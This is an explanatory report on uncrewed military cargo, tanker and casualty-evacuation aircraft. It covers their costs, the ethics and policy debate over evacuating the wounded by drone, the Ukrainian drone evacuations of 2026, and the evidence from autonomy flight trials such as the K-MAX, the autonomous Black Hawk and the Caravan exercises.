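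The large aircraft carry far more and fly faster, however, so cost per ton-mile (moving one ton one mile) is a fairer measure. Assume rounded maximum loads and speeds of 170,000 pounds at 520 miles an hour for the C-17A, 42,000 pounds at 400 for the C-130J, and 3,000 pounds at 200 for the Caravan. The hourly cost divided by the tons carried and the speed gives these results:

| Load to deliver | C-17A | C-130J | Caravan (at an assumed $1,000 an hour) |
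|---|---|---|---|
| A full aircraft | $0.47 | $0.91 | $3.33 |
| 14,812 pounds | $5.44 | $2.59 | $3.38 (five flights) |
| 3,000 pounds | $26.85 | $12.79 | $3.33 |

The load in the middle row is the actual average McGowan reports for American military fixed-wing flights within Afghanistan in the first half of 2009, when large transports often flew far from full.

When every aircraft is full, the Caravan costs more than three times as much per ton-mile as the C-130J and seven times as much as the C-17A. To match a full C-130J, the Caravan would have to cost about $274 an hour to fly. When there are only 3,000 pounds to deliver, the order reverses, and the C-130J costs nearly four times as much as the Caravan.

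The C-130J is cheaper than multiple Caravan flights for loads above 9,000 pounds, which would require a fourth Caravan flight. Air Mobility Command's average load after September 2001 was about 7,500 pounds, just light enough for the Caravan to be cheaper. But the average flight also carried more than ten passengers, who could not travel on cargo drones. The result also depends on the assumed price. At $2,000 an hour, the Caravan would be cheaper than the C-130J only for loads that fit in a single flight.

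Most of this saving comes from the size of the aircraft. In the same six months of 2009, civilian contractors flew about 4,700 flights in Afghanistan with piloted fixed-wing aircraft, carrying an average of 1,166 pounds of cargo. A crewed Caravan would also cost less than a C-130J for small loads. The cost figures therefore support buying small aircraft, and the case for flying them without crews has to rest mainly on danger or a shortage of pilots. McGowan adds that contractors could not go everywhere or carry every kind of cargo. The flights they could not make are often the ones on which a commander would least like to risk a crew.

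### Tankers: the MQ-25 and the KC-46

Refuelling is easier to automate than airlift in one respect, because nobody has to unload a tanker at a remote strip. General Jacqueline Van Ovost, then head of US Transportation Command, said in 2024 that she would add autonomy to refuelling first, because software could already guide some booms. Trevithick reported that year that Boeing and Airbus had both demonstrated such technology.

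The difficulty is that the Navy's uncrewed refuelling aircraft, the MQ-25 Stingray, is much smaller than the KC-46. The MQ-25, which Boeing builds, holds up to 7.5 tons of fuel and has a range of roughly 500 miles, according to TechRadar. The KC-46 carries about 100 tons and has a range of nearly 7,400 miles. The two ranges may not be comparable, because a tanker that gives away its fuel cannot fly as far as one that keeps it. The fuel figures are easier to compare, and the 14 MQ-25s the Navy has ordered would together hold about as much as one KC-46.

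Several small tankers could still be useful where one large one could not survive. They could spread out, and if one were lost, the force would lose 7.5 tons of fuel instead of 100. But they would have to start from a ship or airfield close to the fighting, and somebody would have to bring the fuel there.

Taking the crew off a large tanker would not make it harder to shoot down. Bailey defined the problem as tanker access, meaning whether tankers can get close enough to the fighting to be useful, and proposed protecting them. If an enemy destroys an uncrewed KC-46, no crew dies aboard, but the fighters waiting for its fuel may not get home. Manske similarly argued that the force cannot treat an uncrewed transport as expendable when the mission depends on its cargo. The argument that removing crews keeps them out of danger is therefore strongest for aircraft that are cheap and numerous enough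 to lose.

### Unloading and communications

Van Ovost asked how an aircraft that had flown itself the last stretch to an airfield or a road would unload, turn around and fly back. On the C-130, the loadmaster handles much of this work. McGowan would have soldiers do it with the hoist, and the SkyCourier's designers hope a nose door and built-in loading equipment will make it easier.

These replies are reasonable for a garrison, where there are people who want the cargo. They are less convincing for an empty strip where troops will arrive later, or for a return load. Somebody has to check that return cargo is secure, correctly balanced and safe to fly, and a tired infantryman may never have done it. McGowan proposed that the latches holding the cargo should weigh it, and that the aircraft should be unable to take off without enough fuel for that weight. This would catch an overload but would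 not detect hazards such as a leaking fuel can.

Communications are a harder problem. McGowan noted that satellite signals between a ground station and a distant drone can take several seconds, a delay that is harmless in cruise but dangerous just above a runway. The aircraft he proposed would therefore land itself. If it lost its link on the approach, it would follow a stored instruction to hold, go to the next stop, land anyway or return to base.

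He considered lost links a minor cause of accidents, but several drones had crashed in icing or other bad weather while following their stored routes, because no pilot could steer them around it. He proposed letting the aircraft detect and avoid such hazards on their own.

Letting an aircraft choose its own route when it loses contact would probably save aircraft, but it gives the machine more to decide when nobody can overrule it. Enemies are also most likely to jam communications where commanders most want to spare their crews. Supporters of uncrewed cargo flights to dangerous islands therefore have to accept that an aircraft may sometimes choose its own way home. Many commanders would accept this for a load of rations, but they would have more to consider if the aircraft were carrying wounded soldiers.

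### Adding autonomy while crews are still aboard

Merlin proposes to start with crews still aboard. It plans to install its software on the C-130J under a US Special Operations Command programme, which moved into aircraft integration this year after a detailed design review. George told reporters that this would let the Air Force develop the software step by step and have it ready when an uncrewed tanker is ready. He also said that none of it matters without certification, which the company does not yet have. Merlin has set no date for the C-130J to fly with the software.

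Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that another company, Reliable Robotics, wants cargo aircraft that can fly with a full crew, a small one or none, depending on the mission. The company studied large Air Force jets and concluded that they would need only "modest" changes to use its system, according to AIAA's *Reliable Robotics Completes Study for USAF Examining Autonomous Flight* (2023). Reliable Robotics sells the system, and its study did not focus on any particular aircraft, so "modest" is hard to assess.

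Keeping the crew aboard addresses some of the objections. The aircraft keeps its payload and range, the loadmaster still handles the cargo, and a pilot can take over if the software fails or the link drops. But it postpones the main benefit of removing crews, which is putting fewer people in danger. The Air Force does learn how the software performs, but mostly on flights where a pilot is there to help.

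Smaller crews would bring part of the benefit sooner. Air Mobility Command has experimented with flying tankers and transports with skeleton crews, which could let the same number of pilots fly more missions in a war. Trevithick notes that these plans have raised safety questions, including what happens if the only pilot collapses. Software that could land the aircraft by itself would therefore be useful even on crewed flights.

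## The case for evacuating casualties in uncrewed aircraft

Some supporters of uncrewed aircraft would let them carry wounded soldiers as well as cargo. They argue that a drone, though not necessarily as good as a helicopter with a medic aboard, is better than a long wait for one or no evacuation at all.

In the earlier example, enemy missiles keep the C-130 away from the island garrison, so a small uncrewed aircraft brings the generator part instead. Suppose a mine then badly injures a soldier's leg, the clinic has no surgeon, and the drone is about to fly home empty. Supporters of uncrewed evacuation would put the soldier on it. The US Air Force rule that requires medical staff in the cabin would not apply, because it governs aeromedical evacuation and this flight would be casualty evacuation.

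### Why crewed helicopters may not come

Helicopters are expected to stay away because militaries are planning for a much larger war than those in Iraq and Afghanistan. HDIAC's *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation* (2024), a report from a US Defense Department information centre, describes a return to large-scale combat of a kind the United States and its allies have not seen for over 70 years. It warns of overwhelming numbers of casualties, too few medical staff and supplies, and contested airspace that would limit evacuation. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, concludes that medical evacuation units will have to refuse some requests.

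Drones and air defences in Ukraine make it increasingly hard for crewed helicopters to carry out rescues without being seen or attacked, according to C4ISRNET. Spilsbury, Miles and colleagues write that Russia's long-range drone operations have severely restricted the movement of casualties and increased the danger to medical staff. Painting a red cross on the aircraft may not help much, since many commentators cited in *Military Healthcare Ethics* have noted that medical emblems give little protection in this war.

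Hicks and Stoodley (2022), in *Flying Dirty*, add a case in which the danger is chemical or biological. A helicopter that collects casualties from contaminated ground brings some of the contamination back, and cleaning cannot remove all of it. The crew must also fly in protective equipment that tires them and makes it harder to see, talk and handle the controls. Hicks, a Navy bomb disposal officer, and Stoodley, an Air Force flight engineer, propose using uncrewed aircraft to shuttle the wounded out of the contaminated area and transfer them to crewed aircraft at its edge.

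All this is good evidence that commanders will want to keep crews away, but weaker evidence that a drone would get through, since removing the crew does not by itself make an aircraft harder to hit. An uncrewed flight also lets the medic stay on the ground, where there may be other people to treat. When medics are scarce, this could matter as much as keeping crews out of danger.

### The NATO principle and what "relative" means

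A NATO research group studied casualty evacuation in uncrewed aircraft for three years and published its findings in 2012. *Left Behind* (Scharre, 2014) reports that the group found no reason for a blanket ban, because some uncrewed vehicles might be unsafe for casualties but others might not be. Thirteen Americans took part, and the group consulted another thirteen American defence officials.

The group's best-known statement, in the paper *Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Casualty Evacuation: What needs to be done?*, is that casualty evacuation by drone is ethically, legally, clinically and operationally permissible "so long as the relative risk to the casualty is not increased". In its technical report, the group set out "safe ride standards" for such flights and predicted that forces would carry casualties this way as soon as cargo drones or optionally crewed aircraft reached the battlefield.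 That prediction was premature. An uncrewed cargo helicopter, the K-MAX, was already working in Afghanistan by 2014, as Scharre notes, but the best-documented flights with wounded soldiers aboard took place in 2026.

The word "relative" in the principle means that whether the drone is acceptable depends on the alternatives, even when the aircraft, route and wound are the same. For the soldier on the island, the drone probably fails the test if a helicopter with a medic can arrive in an hour, but it may pass easily if the alternative is a night at a clinic without a surgeon. A commander applying the principle therefore has to know what else is available, and guess how long it will take, before judging the drone.

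The principle also covers only the casualty's risk. Suppose a helicopter could reach the island, but its crew of four would have a fair chance of dying on the way, while the drone would be slightly more dangerous for the soldier than the helicopter. Read literally, the NATO wording rules out the drone. But many commanders would refuse to send the helicopter, as they can now. The drone would then only have to be safer for the soldier than waiting, so the same flight would be permitted without anyone having to justify refusing the helicopter.

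In *Rethinking Casualty Evacuation*, Manzo and Walz consider uncrewed evacuation ethically acceptable when the benefits of fast, safe transport outweigh the risks, including the lack of care on the way and enemy interference. Their ethical considerations also include protecting the medical team and preserving the force's capability, so a commander using this test could openly weigh the four crew members against the soldier. Manzo and Walz work at a US Army field hospital and a military graduate programme in health administration. Their paper is a poster that describes no method, participants or data, so its conclusion is an ethical judgement rather than an empirical result.

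Neither test is specific enough for a medic beside the airstrip to act on. Somebody has to turn the tests into clinical guidelines that specify which patients can travel unattended given their injuries, for how long, and after what treatment on the ground. Without such guidelines, two medics could apply the same test to the same leg wound and give their commander opposite advice. The En Route Care Research Center's *Advancing prehospital combat casualty evacuation* (2021) addressed the first part of that work, selecting patients, for the US military.

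### The US Army's ban and the arguments against it

The US Army's medical department opposed uncrewed evacuation in memoranda of 2006, 2009 and 2013. According to Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for new technologies, the department accepted that a robot might drag a casualty a short distance out of the line of fire, but opposed evacuating patients to a place of treatment without a person accompanying them. It argued that a vehicle without a pilot had to be at least as safe as one with a pilot, and that medical staff had to stay with the patient to meet the standard of care.

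Scharre agrees with the department about medical evacuation and would keep funding dedicated aircraft with medics as long as they give better care. But commanders turn to casualty evacuation when those aircraft are unavailable, and he thinks the ban on uncrewed aircraft makes no sense in that situation. The department cited a standard of the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee, and Scharre replies that peacetime civilian standards assume choices that a commander in battle may not have. The Army already trusts commanders with life-and-death decisions in combat, and Scharre would also trust them to decide whether a wounded soldier is better off with the medic or on the drone.

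It was unclear whether the ban bound anyone, because the department had called its document a position paper and casualty evacuation is the ground commander's responsibility. Scharre worried mainly that the ban would discourage funding. The Defense Department's long-term plan for uncrewed systems repeated that policy prohibited evacuating casualties in uncrewed aircraft, and officials who accepted this would probably not pay to equip a cargo helicopter to carry a stretcher. A commander willing to ignore the memorandum might then have no suitable aircraft.

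He proposed a four-part policy:

- Keep allowing uncrewed vehicles to pull casualties out of immediate danger.
- Develop no dedicated uncrewed medical evacuation aircraft until care and safety match those of crewed ones, but pay for research that might get there.
- Allow casualty evacuation if the vehicle is safe for people and the commander on the ground judges that speed outweighs the temporary loss of care.
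- Fund the changes that cargo drones need in order to carry people.

The third part is stricter than NATO's principle, which compares the drone with the alternative and so can allow a rather dangerous drone if waiting is worse. Scharre wants the vehicle to be safe for people before the commander weighs the alternatives. He does not say how safe, and a very high standard would bring back much of the ban.

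Eight years later, Hicks and Stoodley still named policy as the main obstacle. They expect projects that aim for full medical care aboard an uncrewed aircraft to remain slow because the standards are high. They propose moving "casualties as cargo" now, outside the standards for medical evacuation, and adding treatment in flight once doctors have tested and approved it. They suggest using the electric air taxis that companies are developing for cities. One estimate they cite is that such an aircraft would cost about $700 an hour, against roughly $5,000 for an Army Black Hawk helicopter and more than $25,000 for an Air Force Osprey. The $700 is a forecast for aircraft not yet in service, and a helicopter that carries several casualties at once would close much of the gap in cost per casualty.

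They also argue that an aircraft designed to fly civilian families without a pilot will be safe enough for an urgent casualty, and perhaps safer than a helicopter whose pilots are wearing gas masks. The comparison is fair, since masked pilots would otherwise fly the mission. But civilian approval would cover peacetime flights between maintained landing sites, with passengers who can sit up and follow instructions. It would be little evidence that the aircraft could safely land in a field, with its signals jammed, to collect someone who is losing blood.

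The argument for a lower standard is nevertheless sound. A casualty is no safer under a rule that forbids an imperfect aircraft when nothing better is available. This leaves open whether any aircraft is good enough to benefit from a change in the rule, and most of the public evidence on that question comes from Ukraine.

### Evacuations by drone in Ukraine

On 19 October 2026, Ukraine's military announced that an aerial drone had carried a wounded infantryman away from the front. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Makes Battlefield History With World's First Drone Airlift of Wounded Soldier* reports that he had spent nearly 500 days at a forward position, living on supplies delivered by drone. Mines and Russian drones made the route too dangerous even for a ground robot. The military has not disclosed when or where the flight took place.

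The aircraft was an Ayudag-6, a heavy six-rotor drone from the Ukrainian company Gurzuf Defence. It was originally meant as a bomber, according to Jalopnik's *Ukraine Evacuates Wounded Soldier Via Giant Drone*. UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a wounded soldier from the front lines* describes how the soldiers who planned the rescue worked with the company to stop the drone from tipping over or swaying too much, and tested the arrangement beforehand. One drone then brought the infantryman equipment fitted with carabiners. A second arrived with a winch, and he secured himself to it while his comrades guided him from a distance.

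Gurzuf says the mission covered 62 kilometres in just under 75 minutes, an average of about 50 kilometres an hour. If those figures include the outward flight, the wounded man spent much less than 75 minutes in the air. He survived, and the military says his life is no longer in danger.

A week later, another unit reported two more evacuations, this time with an aircraft built for the purpose. The StarGate, from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, has six rotors and an enclosed capsule for the casualty, and its maker says it can carry 330 pounds. According to the Associated Press report *Ukraine's military debuts aerial rescue drones hoping to cut evacuation times* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), it collected two soldiers with severe limb injuries on separate missions, from positions about three miles from the Russian border. The regiment had first tested the aircraft for several weeks.

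One of the two, a 24-year-old with the call sign Izyum, told the agency that he had lost half of one foot and a lot of blood. He had waited two days and could not walk the 12 miles out. He and his comrades had worried that the drone would get stuck on landing, because fibre-optic cable lay tangled in the tall grass. The flight took less than 15 minutes. His case is close to the one supporters have in mind, in which waiting brings the casualty no nearer to a hospital and no helicopter is on offer.

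The Ayudag flight and the StarGate flights were both claimed to be the first of their kind, but these claims may be wrong. In August 2023, B1TV's *Ucraina își evacuează soldații răniți cu drona* relayed a Business Insider report that Ukraine was already moving its wounded on large drones able to carry 180 kilograms for 69 kilometres. The report lacked information on how often or where this happened, so it does not establish that any particular person flew.

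The documented total is therefore three people on two types of aircraft. Apart from Izyum's own account, the reports come from the units and manufacturers involved. They show that such flights are possible, but not how often they fail, because nobody has published the number of attempts, and armies and manufacturers have little reason to release video of a failure.

In a related operation in 2025, a Ukrainian brigade tried to fly an electric bicycle weighing almost 40 kilograms to a wounded soldier whom Russian forces had surrounded. According to Lrytas' *Neįtikėtinas ukrainiečių išradingumas* (2025), the first attempt failed when Russian forces shot the delivery down, and the second when the drone's motors burned out. The third succeeded. The soldier rode 400 metres, hit a mine, walked another 200 metres to meet his comrades, and finished the journey on a second bicycle. Three attempts are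 too few to estimate a failure rate, and these drones were not built to carry people, but either failure would probably have killed a passenger.

Ukraine has more experience with ground robots. *Zmii-500 ground drone of Khartiia Brigade rescues wounded soldier* (Cherevko, 2025) reported in August 2025 that one had delivered food, water and fuel to an infantry position and brought back a soldier with a serious leg injury, travelling 34 kilometres in all. Other robots from the same brigade had carried casualties 12 and 13 kilometres. These cases support using a supply vehicle's empty return trip to evacuate the wounded. They are poor evidence about flying, because a drone that loses power with someone aboard cannot stop and wait for help as a ground robot can.

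The American evidence is even thinner. Jalopnik reports that the US Army tested something very similar in May, using a dummy instead of a casualty.

### No medic, enemy interference and consent

The most obvious objection is that nobody aboard can help if the patient gets worse. Jalopnik points out that such a rescue works only if the soldier can survive the flight. Supporters accept this, but reply that he may have no care on the ground either. This was true of the infantryman, who had no medic at his isolated position. The soldier in the island example, however, would be leaving a clinic where staff could at least watch him and treat his pain. The reply is therefore much stronger for people cut off alone than for casualties who have medical staff with them.

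The enemy may also shoot at the drone or jam it. The StarGate carries signal jammers and can navigate autonomously when Russian forces interfere with its signals. Gurzuf says its flight needed electronic protection and airspace monitoring throughout. Such measures reduce the danger by an unknown amount. If the link fails, the software may have to choose the route back with a wounded man aboard, and a commander might reasonably refuse to allow that unless leaving him in place was worse. The law may also offer little protection, because the Geneva Conventions' provisions on medical transport do not mention drones, according to *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*.

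Consent is a harder problem than the Ukrainian cases suggest. The infantryman had to fasten himself to the winch, so the flight could hardly have happened against his will. But an unconscious soldier cannot agree or refuse, and a conscious one may be in shock, in pain, or afraid of what his commander will think if he says no.

Manzo and Walz suggest discussing uncrewed evacuation with troops before they deploy and including it in exercises. They expect this to support soldiers' autonomy and to prevent "ethical paralysis" in combat, when somebody has to decide quickly. A soldier who has practised lying in the capsule knows better what he is agreeing to than one who first sees it when he is wounded. Manzo and Walz also want designers to consider how the aircraft affects its passengers psychologically.

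But a soldier who agrees in advance to be evacuated by drone does not know what wound he will have, how far the drone must fly or who will be shooting at it. He may also feel unable to refuse if everyone in his unit signs the same form. The discussion is more useful if it records who would not want to be moved this way, and in what circumstances, than if it only collects general consent. When a casualty cannot speak, the medic and commander would still have to decide for him, as they do when they put him in a truck.

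### From last resort to routine

Gharst and Tulio (2026) argue for using drones across US Army medical work, from delivering supplies to casualty evacuation to full medical evacuation from remote places straight to a field hospital. An army could introduce these uses in stages, flying blood and bandages first, then stable patients, and critical patients only after it had a long record and some means of treating them on the way. Early failures would then destroy supplies rather than kill patients, and each stage would provide evidence for the next.

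This cautious order conflicts with the NATO principle. A stable patient can usually wait, so even a small risk from the flight may leave him worse off. A critical patient cut off from help would gain most from leaving but is also most at risk on a journey without care. Ukraine began with supply drones, as the sequence recommends, but then went straight to evacuating severely wounded men from places nobody else could reach. Patients who need surgery soon but little attention before it fit both approaches, such as someone whose comrade has already put a tourniquet on his bleeding leg. A peacetime force could gather more evidence first with instrumented dummies and, later, healthy volunteers.

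Success could create another problem if drone evacuation stops being a last resort. Gurzuf's co-founder, Pavlo Feldblium, says it should remain one, but the commander of the regiment that flew the StarGate told the Associated Press that he intends to create a separate medical aviation unit for such flights. SkyFall also plans a dedicated unit, with its own pilots and deployment specialists. A trained team should be safer than an improvised one, but setting aside aircraft and staff for the wounded weakens the main excuse for doing without a medic, which was that nothing better could be found in time.

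The NATO principle does little to stop a force from buying rescue drones and letting its helicopters and medical crews dwindle. As they dwindle, waiting becomes more dangerous, so the drone passes the comparison more often without having improved. Scharre's proposal guards against this by keeping the money for dedicated medical evacuation in crewed aircraft until uncrewed ones can match them. As a simpler check, a force could also record which crewed aircraft was unavailable, and why, each time it sends a casualty by drone. Supporters intend the drones for times when enemy fire keeps crewed aircraft away, so if the usual reason is a shortage of helicopters or medics, the force has been saving money by putting casualties at greater risk.

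## What flight trials show about safety

Uncrewed cargo aircraft, tankers and casualty drones all depend on software that can fly them without many more crashes than a human crew would have. Trials since 2011 show that software can complete an ordinary flight. It is much less certain how often the software would fail, because there were few flights and many of them had a pilot aboard, ready to take over.

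### The parts of an automated flight

The small uncrewed aircraft that brings the generator part to the island garrison first has to taxi to the runway. For this the software needs a map of the airfield, the aircraft's position to within a metre or two, and sensors that can detect a fuel truck or a person in the way. Somebody also has to talk to the control tower. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes a remote pilot on the ground who serves as pilot in command, updates the flight plan and speaks to controllers through the aircraft's radios. The founder of Xwing, whose autonomy software Joby now uses, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this person needs no flying skills but has to judge, for example, whether the aircraft may enter the runway. A person therefore still makes this serious safety decision on flights that the companies call autonomous.

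Holding the centreline and raising the nose at the right speed are easy to automate on take-off, but deciding when to abandon the take-off is harder. Above a certain speed, the aircraft can no longer brake within the remaining runway. If a serious fault occurs, the software therefore has to abandon the take-off below that speed and continue it above. The software can read an engine gauge faster than a pilot, but it cannot react to an odd vibration or the smell of fuel unless the designers fitted a sensor for it.

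In cruise, most aircraft find their position by GPS, whose signals are weak and easy to jam. The usual backup is inertial navigation, which estimates position by measuring every acceleration and turn and adding them up. Small errors accumulate, at roughly one nautical mile an hour for a good unit. After two hours over the sea, the estimate could be off by two nautical miles, which is close enough to find an island but not its runway. Cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) then have to correct the estimate by matching what they detect to stored images or maps.

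The drone must also avoid other aircraft. Many broadcast their position, but a military aircraft near the fighting may have good reason not to. If it doesn't, the drone has to detect it with its own sensors. When two aircraft fly head-on at 180 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by six nautical miles a minute. A drone that detects the other aircraft at three nautical miles therefore has 30 seconds to recognise it, choose a turn and complete it.

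Choosing a landing site is simple if the destination is a known runway in good condition. At a field or a road, the software has to measure the slope and detect obstacles. Lidar does this well, but it is less reliable at distinguishing firm ground from mud under grass, and it may miss a thin wire that returns too few laser pulses.

Finally, equipment may fail. If one of several computers stops working, the others can take over. If the engine of a single-engine aircraft stops, the software has a few minutes to find a place to land, and there may be people on the ground there. A good trial would test these steps in combination, since a pilot matters most when several problems occur together, such as a jammed GPS signal, a closed runway and a warning light.

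### Flights with nobody aboard

The K-MAX has the longest record of carrying military cargo with no one aboard. Lockheed Martin and Kaman converted the single-seat cargo helicopter to fly uncrewed for the US Marine Corps. From December 2011 until 2014, two of them carried supplies in slings to outposts in southern Afghanistan, mostly at night. They made roughly 1,900 flights and moved about 4.5 million pounds, or about 2,400 pounds a flight. Operators at the main base supervised each flight, and others at the outposts could take over for the delivery.

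An unmanned helicopter crashed in June 2013 while approaching an outpost with about 2,000 pounds of supplies, but nobody was hurt. Marine Corps investigators found that it had met a tailwind where the plan assumed a headwind, and that the helicopter and its load had begun to swing. The operators on the ground had to notice the swinging on a screen, whereas a pilot on board would have felt it start.

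The Black Hawk, the US Army's standard transport helicopter, has flown much less without people aboard. Its first flight with an empty cockpit, in 2022, lasted 30 minutes, according to Military Times' *US Army to demo first crew-free Black Hawk* (2026). That October, pilots landed the aircraft at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, switched control to the computer and got out. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* reports that three demonstration flights there took 2.4 hours in all. Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk, is part of Lockheed Martin, and DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency.

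Lockheed Martin (2022) reports that on one flight the helicopter carried 500 pounds of real and simulated blood for 83 miles and descended into a valley, at times flying only 200 feet above the ground. On another flight it took off with 2,600 pounds on a 40-foot sling, and operators redirected it on the way. That mission included collecting a casualty, presumably a dummy, since the company says no humans were on board. The company reports no faults, but these were the manufacturer's own demonstrations, flown on a military range with few people below.

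### Flights with a pilot ready to take over

The Marine Corps later tested whether troops could call for supplies themselves. Its AACUS programme (Autonomous Aerial Cargo Utility System) fitted lidar, cameras and software to a UH-1H, a Vietnam-era light transport helicopter. At Quantico, Virginia, in December 2017 and in a desert exercise in California in May 2018, marines with a few minutes' training requested deliveries on a tablet. The helicopter planned its route, examined the landing area and chose a spot to land. In California it carried about 500 pounds of water, fuel, food and equipment. A safety pilot sat at the controls, so this is evidence about choosing a landing site under supervision, not about flying with no one aboard.

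Soldiers operated Sikorsky's autonomous Black Hawk in August 2025 at the exercise Northern Strike in Michigan. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes a National Guard sergeant who was not an aviator and had less than an hour's training. From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, he planned a supply flight from 70 nautical miles away, then directed the helicopter over the lake while soldiers aboard made two parachute drops. The helicopter also hovered while soldiers attached a 2,900-pound water tank. After six similar hook-ups with rocket launch tubes, a soldier aboard directed it through a simulated medical evacuation, which ended with the patient's transfer to a piloted Black Hawk.

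A safety pilot was aboard all of these flights. The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise* explains that the exercise took place in civilian-controlled airspace, where American rules restrict uncrewed flight. The sergeant's success shows that the tablet is easy to use in good conditions, but it is weaker evidence that an hour's training is enough, because he never had to handle an emergency alone.

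The US Army is now running its own tests. It received its first converted Black Hawk, the H-60Mx, in March 2026 and said test pilots would examine how well people could control it from the ground and how it performed in complex missions by itself (U.S. Army, 2026). A month later, the Army was still working out which sensors were best and how to connect the autonomy software to the flight controls, according to Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*.

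A rival conversion, the RUC-60, flew in Tennessee on 19 November 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* that it followed the terrain at 300 feet, avoided obstacles with a long-range lidar and checked unprepared landing areas for slopes and other hazards. Operators sent it holding commands from more than 45 nautical miles away. Its makers want it to carry up to 8,000 pounds without continuous communication with the ground. Ryan gives no load for the November flights and does not say whether a pilot was aboard.

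The Cessna Caravan has flown the most trial hours. In an Air Force exercise in California in early 2024, Reliable Robotics controlled one from an airport 120 miles away, and Xwing flew another more than 2,800 miles, including a delivery of equipment between two bases. Clouse reports in *Autonomous aviation transforms logistics during AGILE FLAG 24-3 exercise* that in a second exercise that August, Reliable Robotics and Joby, which had by then acquired Xwing's technology, made 47 flights over five days and covered more than 6,600 miles. They delivered aircraft parts and other supplies. AVweb spreads the 6,600 miles over both exercises and credits them to Joby and Xwing alone, but Clouse works for the laboratory that ran the programme, so his version is probably more accurate.

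Clouse says the aircraft can carry 1,200 pounds for about 1,150 miles. He puts the cost at $1,200 to $1,600 an hour, somewhat above the $1,000 assumed in the earlier cost comparison. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Gets Ambitious with Yearlong Test of Autonomous Cargo Craft* gives 3,000 pounds for the same distance. The larger figure probably applies to shorter trips, since carrying more fuel leaves less capacity for cargo.

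In July 2025 the Caravan flew daily among the Hawaiian islands, supervised by operators nearly 4,000 miles away in Guam. Clouse (2025), in *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*, reports that a safety pilot was aboard each flight and never had to touch the controls. The cargo missions were simulated. Joby Aviation reports a total of more than 7,000 miles and 40 flight hours in *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025); AVweb puts the distance at more than 7,300 miles. Nearly 5,000 of those miles came from one round trip over the Pacific, according to Flying's *Joby Logs 7,000 Autonomous Miles in Military Exercise*. About two-thirds of the distance was therefore flown on a trip with little to hit. The short flights between islands involved more landings and are probably more informative about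 safety.

The September 2026 crossing of the United States was a harder test of flying in civilian traffic and weather. A Caravan flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, with stops at a busy airport in Phoenix, at Fort Worth and at Shaw Air Force Base. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) claims that the aircraft rerouted around thunderstorms and its safety pilot made no control inputs. Supervisors in California and at Shaw were up to 2,323 miles away. The company gives no cargo weight. At the average speed of the 2025 exercise, the crossing would have taken about 18 hours of flying.

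None of these accounts of flights with a safety pilot reports an accident or a forced takeover. That counts in the software's favour, but most of the accounts come from the companies or the offices that paid them, which are unlikely to list faults in a press release. Joby says its aircraft has made more than 400 flights in about 800 automated hours, but it doesn't give the number of times a pilot took over, which would be more useful than the miles flown.

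### The KC-135, the C-130J and automatic refuelling

No trial has put this kind of software in charge of a large Air Force transport or tanker for a whole flight. Work on the KC-135 tanker began with data-collection flights in 2024, when Merlin's engineers flew with Air Force pilots. In July of that year the company started a campaign of three flights to collect data for tuning its flight controls. Trevithick reported at the time that Merlin aimed to demonstrate its software on the tanker in flight within a year. AVweb's September 2026 summary of the work mentions the data flights but no demonstration. Merlin's C-130J project has no flight results yet either.

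Macey (2023) reports in *Reliable Robotics Advances Autonomy Solution for USAF Study* that the company's own paper study of large jets also found that its system could meet civilian certification's reliability requirements on these aircraft. But computer reliability is only part of the problem. A KC-135 weighs more than 30 times as much as a Caravan when both are full, needs a much longer runway and has four engines that can fail in different combinations. A collision or a crash into a town would also be far worse than with a Caravan.

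Automated refuelling is further along because engineers automated one task and left the rest of the flight to people. On most Air Force tankers, an operator steers the boom, a rigid pipe, into a socket on the receiving aircraft. Airbus developed a system that does this steering on its A330 tanker. Cameras locate the socket, software calculates its distance and angle, and the boom's controls keep the tip lined up. When the receiving aircraft is steady enough, the system extends the boom and makes contact. The operator starts the process, monitors it and can stop it.

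In 2020 an Airbus test tanker made 120 automatic contacts with a Portuguese F-16 over 45 flight hours. No fuel flowed during these "dry" contacts. Further tests with Singapore's air force followed, and in July 2022 Spain's military certification authority approved the automatic refuelling system for daylight use. It is the clearest European case of air mobility automation moving from trials to approval.

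The automated refuelling system in the Airbus trials can stop safely within seconds. If its cameras lose track of the receiving aircraft's fuel socket, it can pull the boom back and the two aircraft can move apart. An uncrewed transport an hour out over the sea has to keep flying whatever goes wrong. The trials therefore support automating other tasks that a person can interrupt, but they do little to show that a tanker could operate safely without pilots.

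### Jamming, enemy fire, damaged runways and passengers

The island garrison needs an uncrewed aircraft because of enemy missiles. Almost none of the flights above took place in conditions like that.

- **Jamming.** None of the published accounts describes an enemy, or a test team acting as one, jamming the GPS or the control link throughout a flight. The operators in Guam had a working link, and so did those who supervised the American crossing. A Caravan's sensors may be able to guide it to a runway without GPS, but the trials have not shown how often that works.
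- **Enemy fire.** The K-MAX flew in a war, against insurgents who had few weapons that could reach it at night and no modern air defences. No trial has tested whether software can fly an aircraft with a hole in its wing, something that crews have occasionally managed.
- **Damaged runways.** The helicopters chose unprepared landing areas, but nobody had cratered them. The Caravans mostly used working airfields. A crater may be easy to see from above, while small pieces of metal that can burst a tyre are not.
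- **Heavy aircraft.** The heaviest aircraft in these trials to fly a whole mission automatically was the Black Hawk, at around ten tons. A loaded C-130J weighs more than 70.
- **Passengers.** Soldiers rode in the Black Hawk in Michigan with a pilot in front of them. Asked whether Sikorsky might fly people in the cabin with nobody in the cockpit, a company official told The War Zone that this was for the customer to decide.

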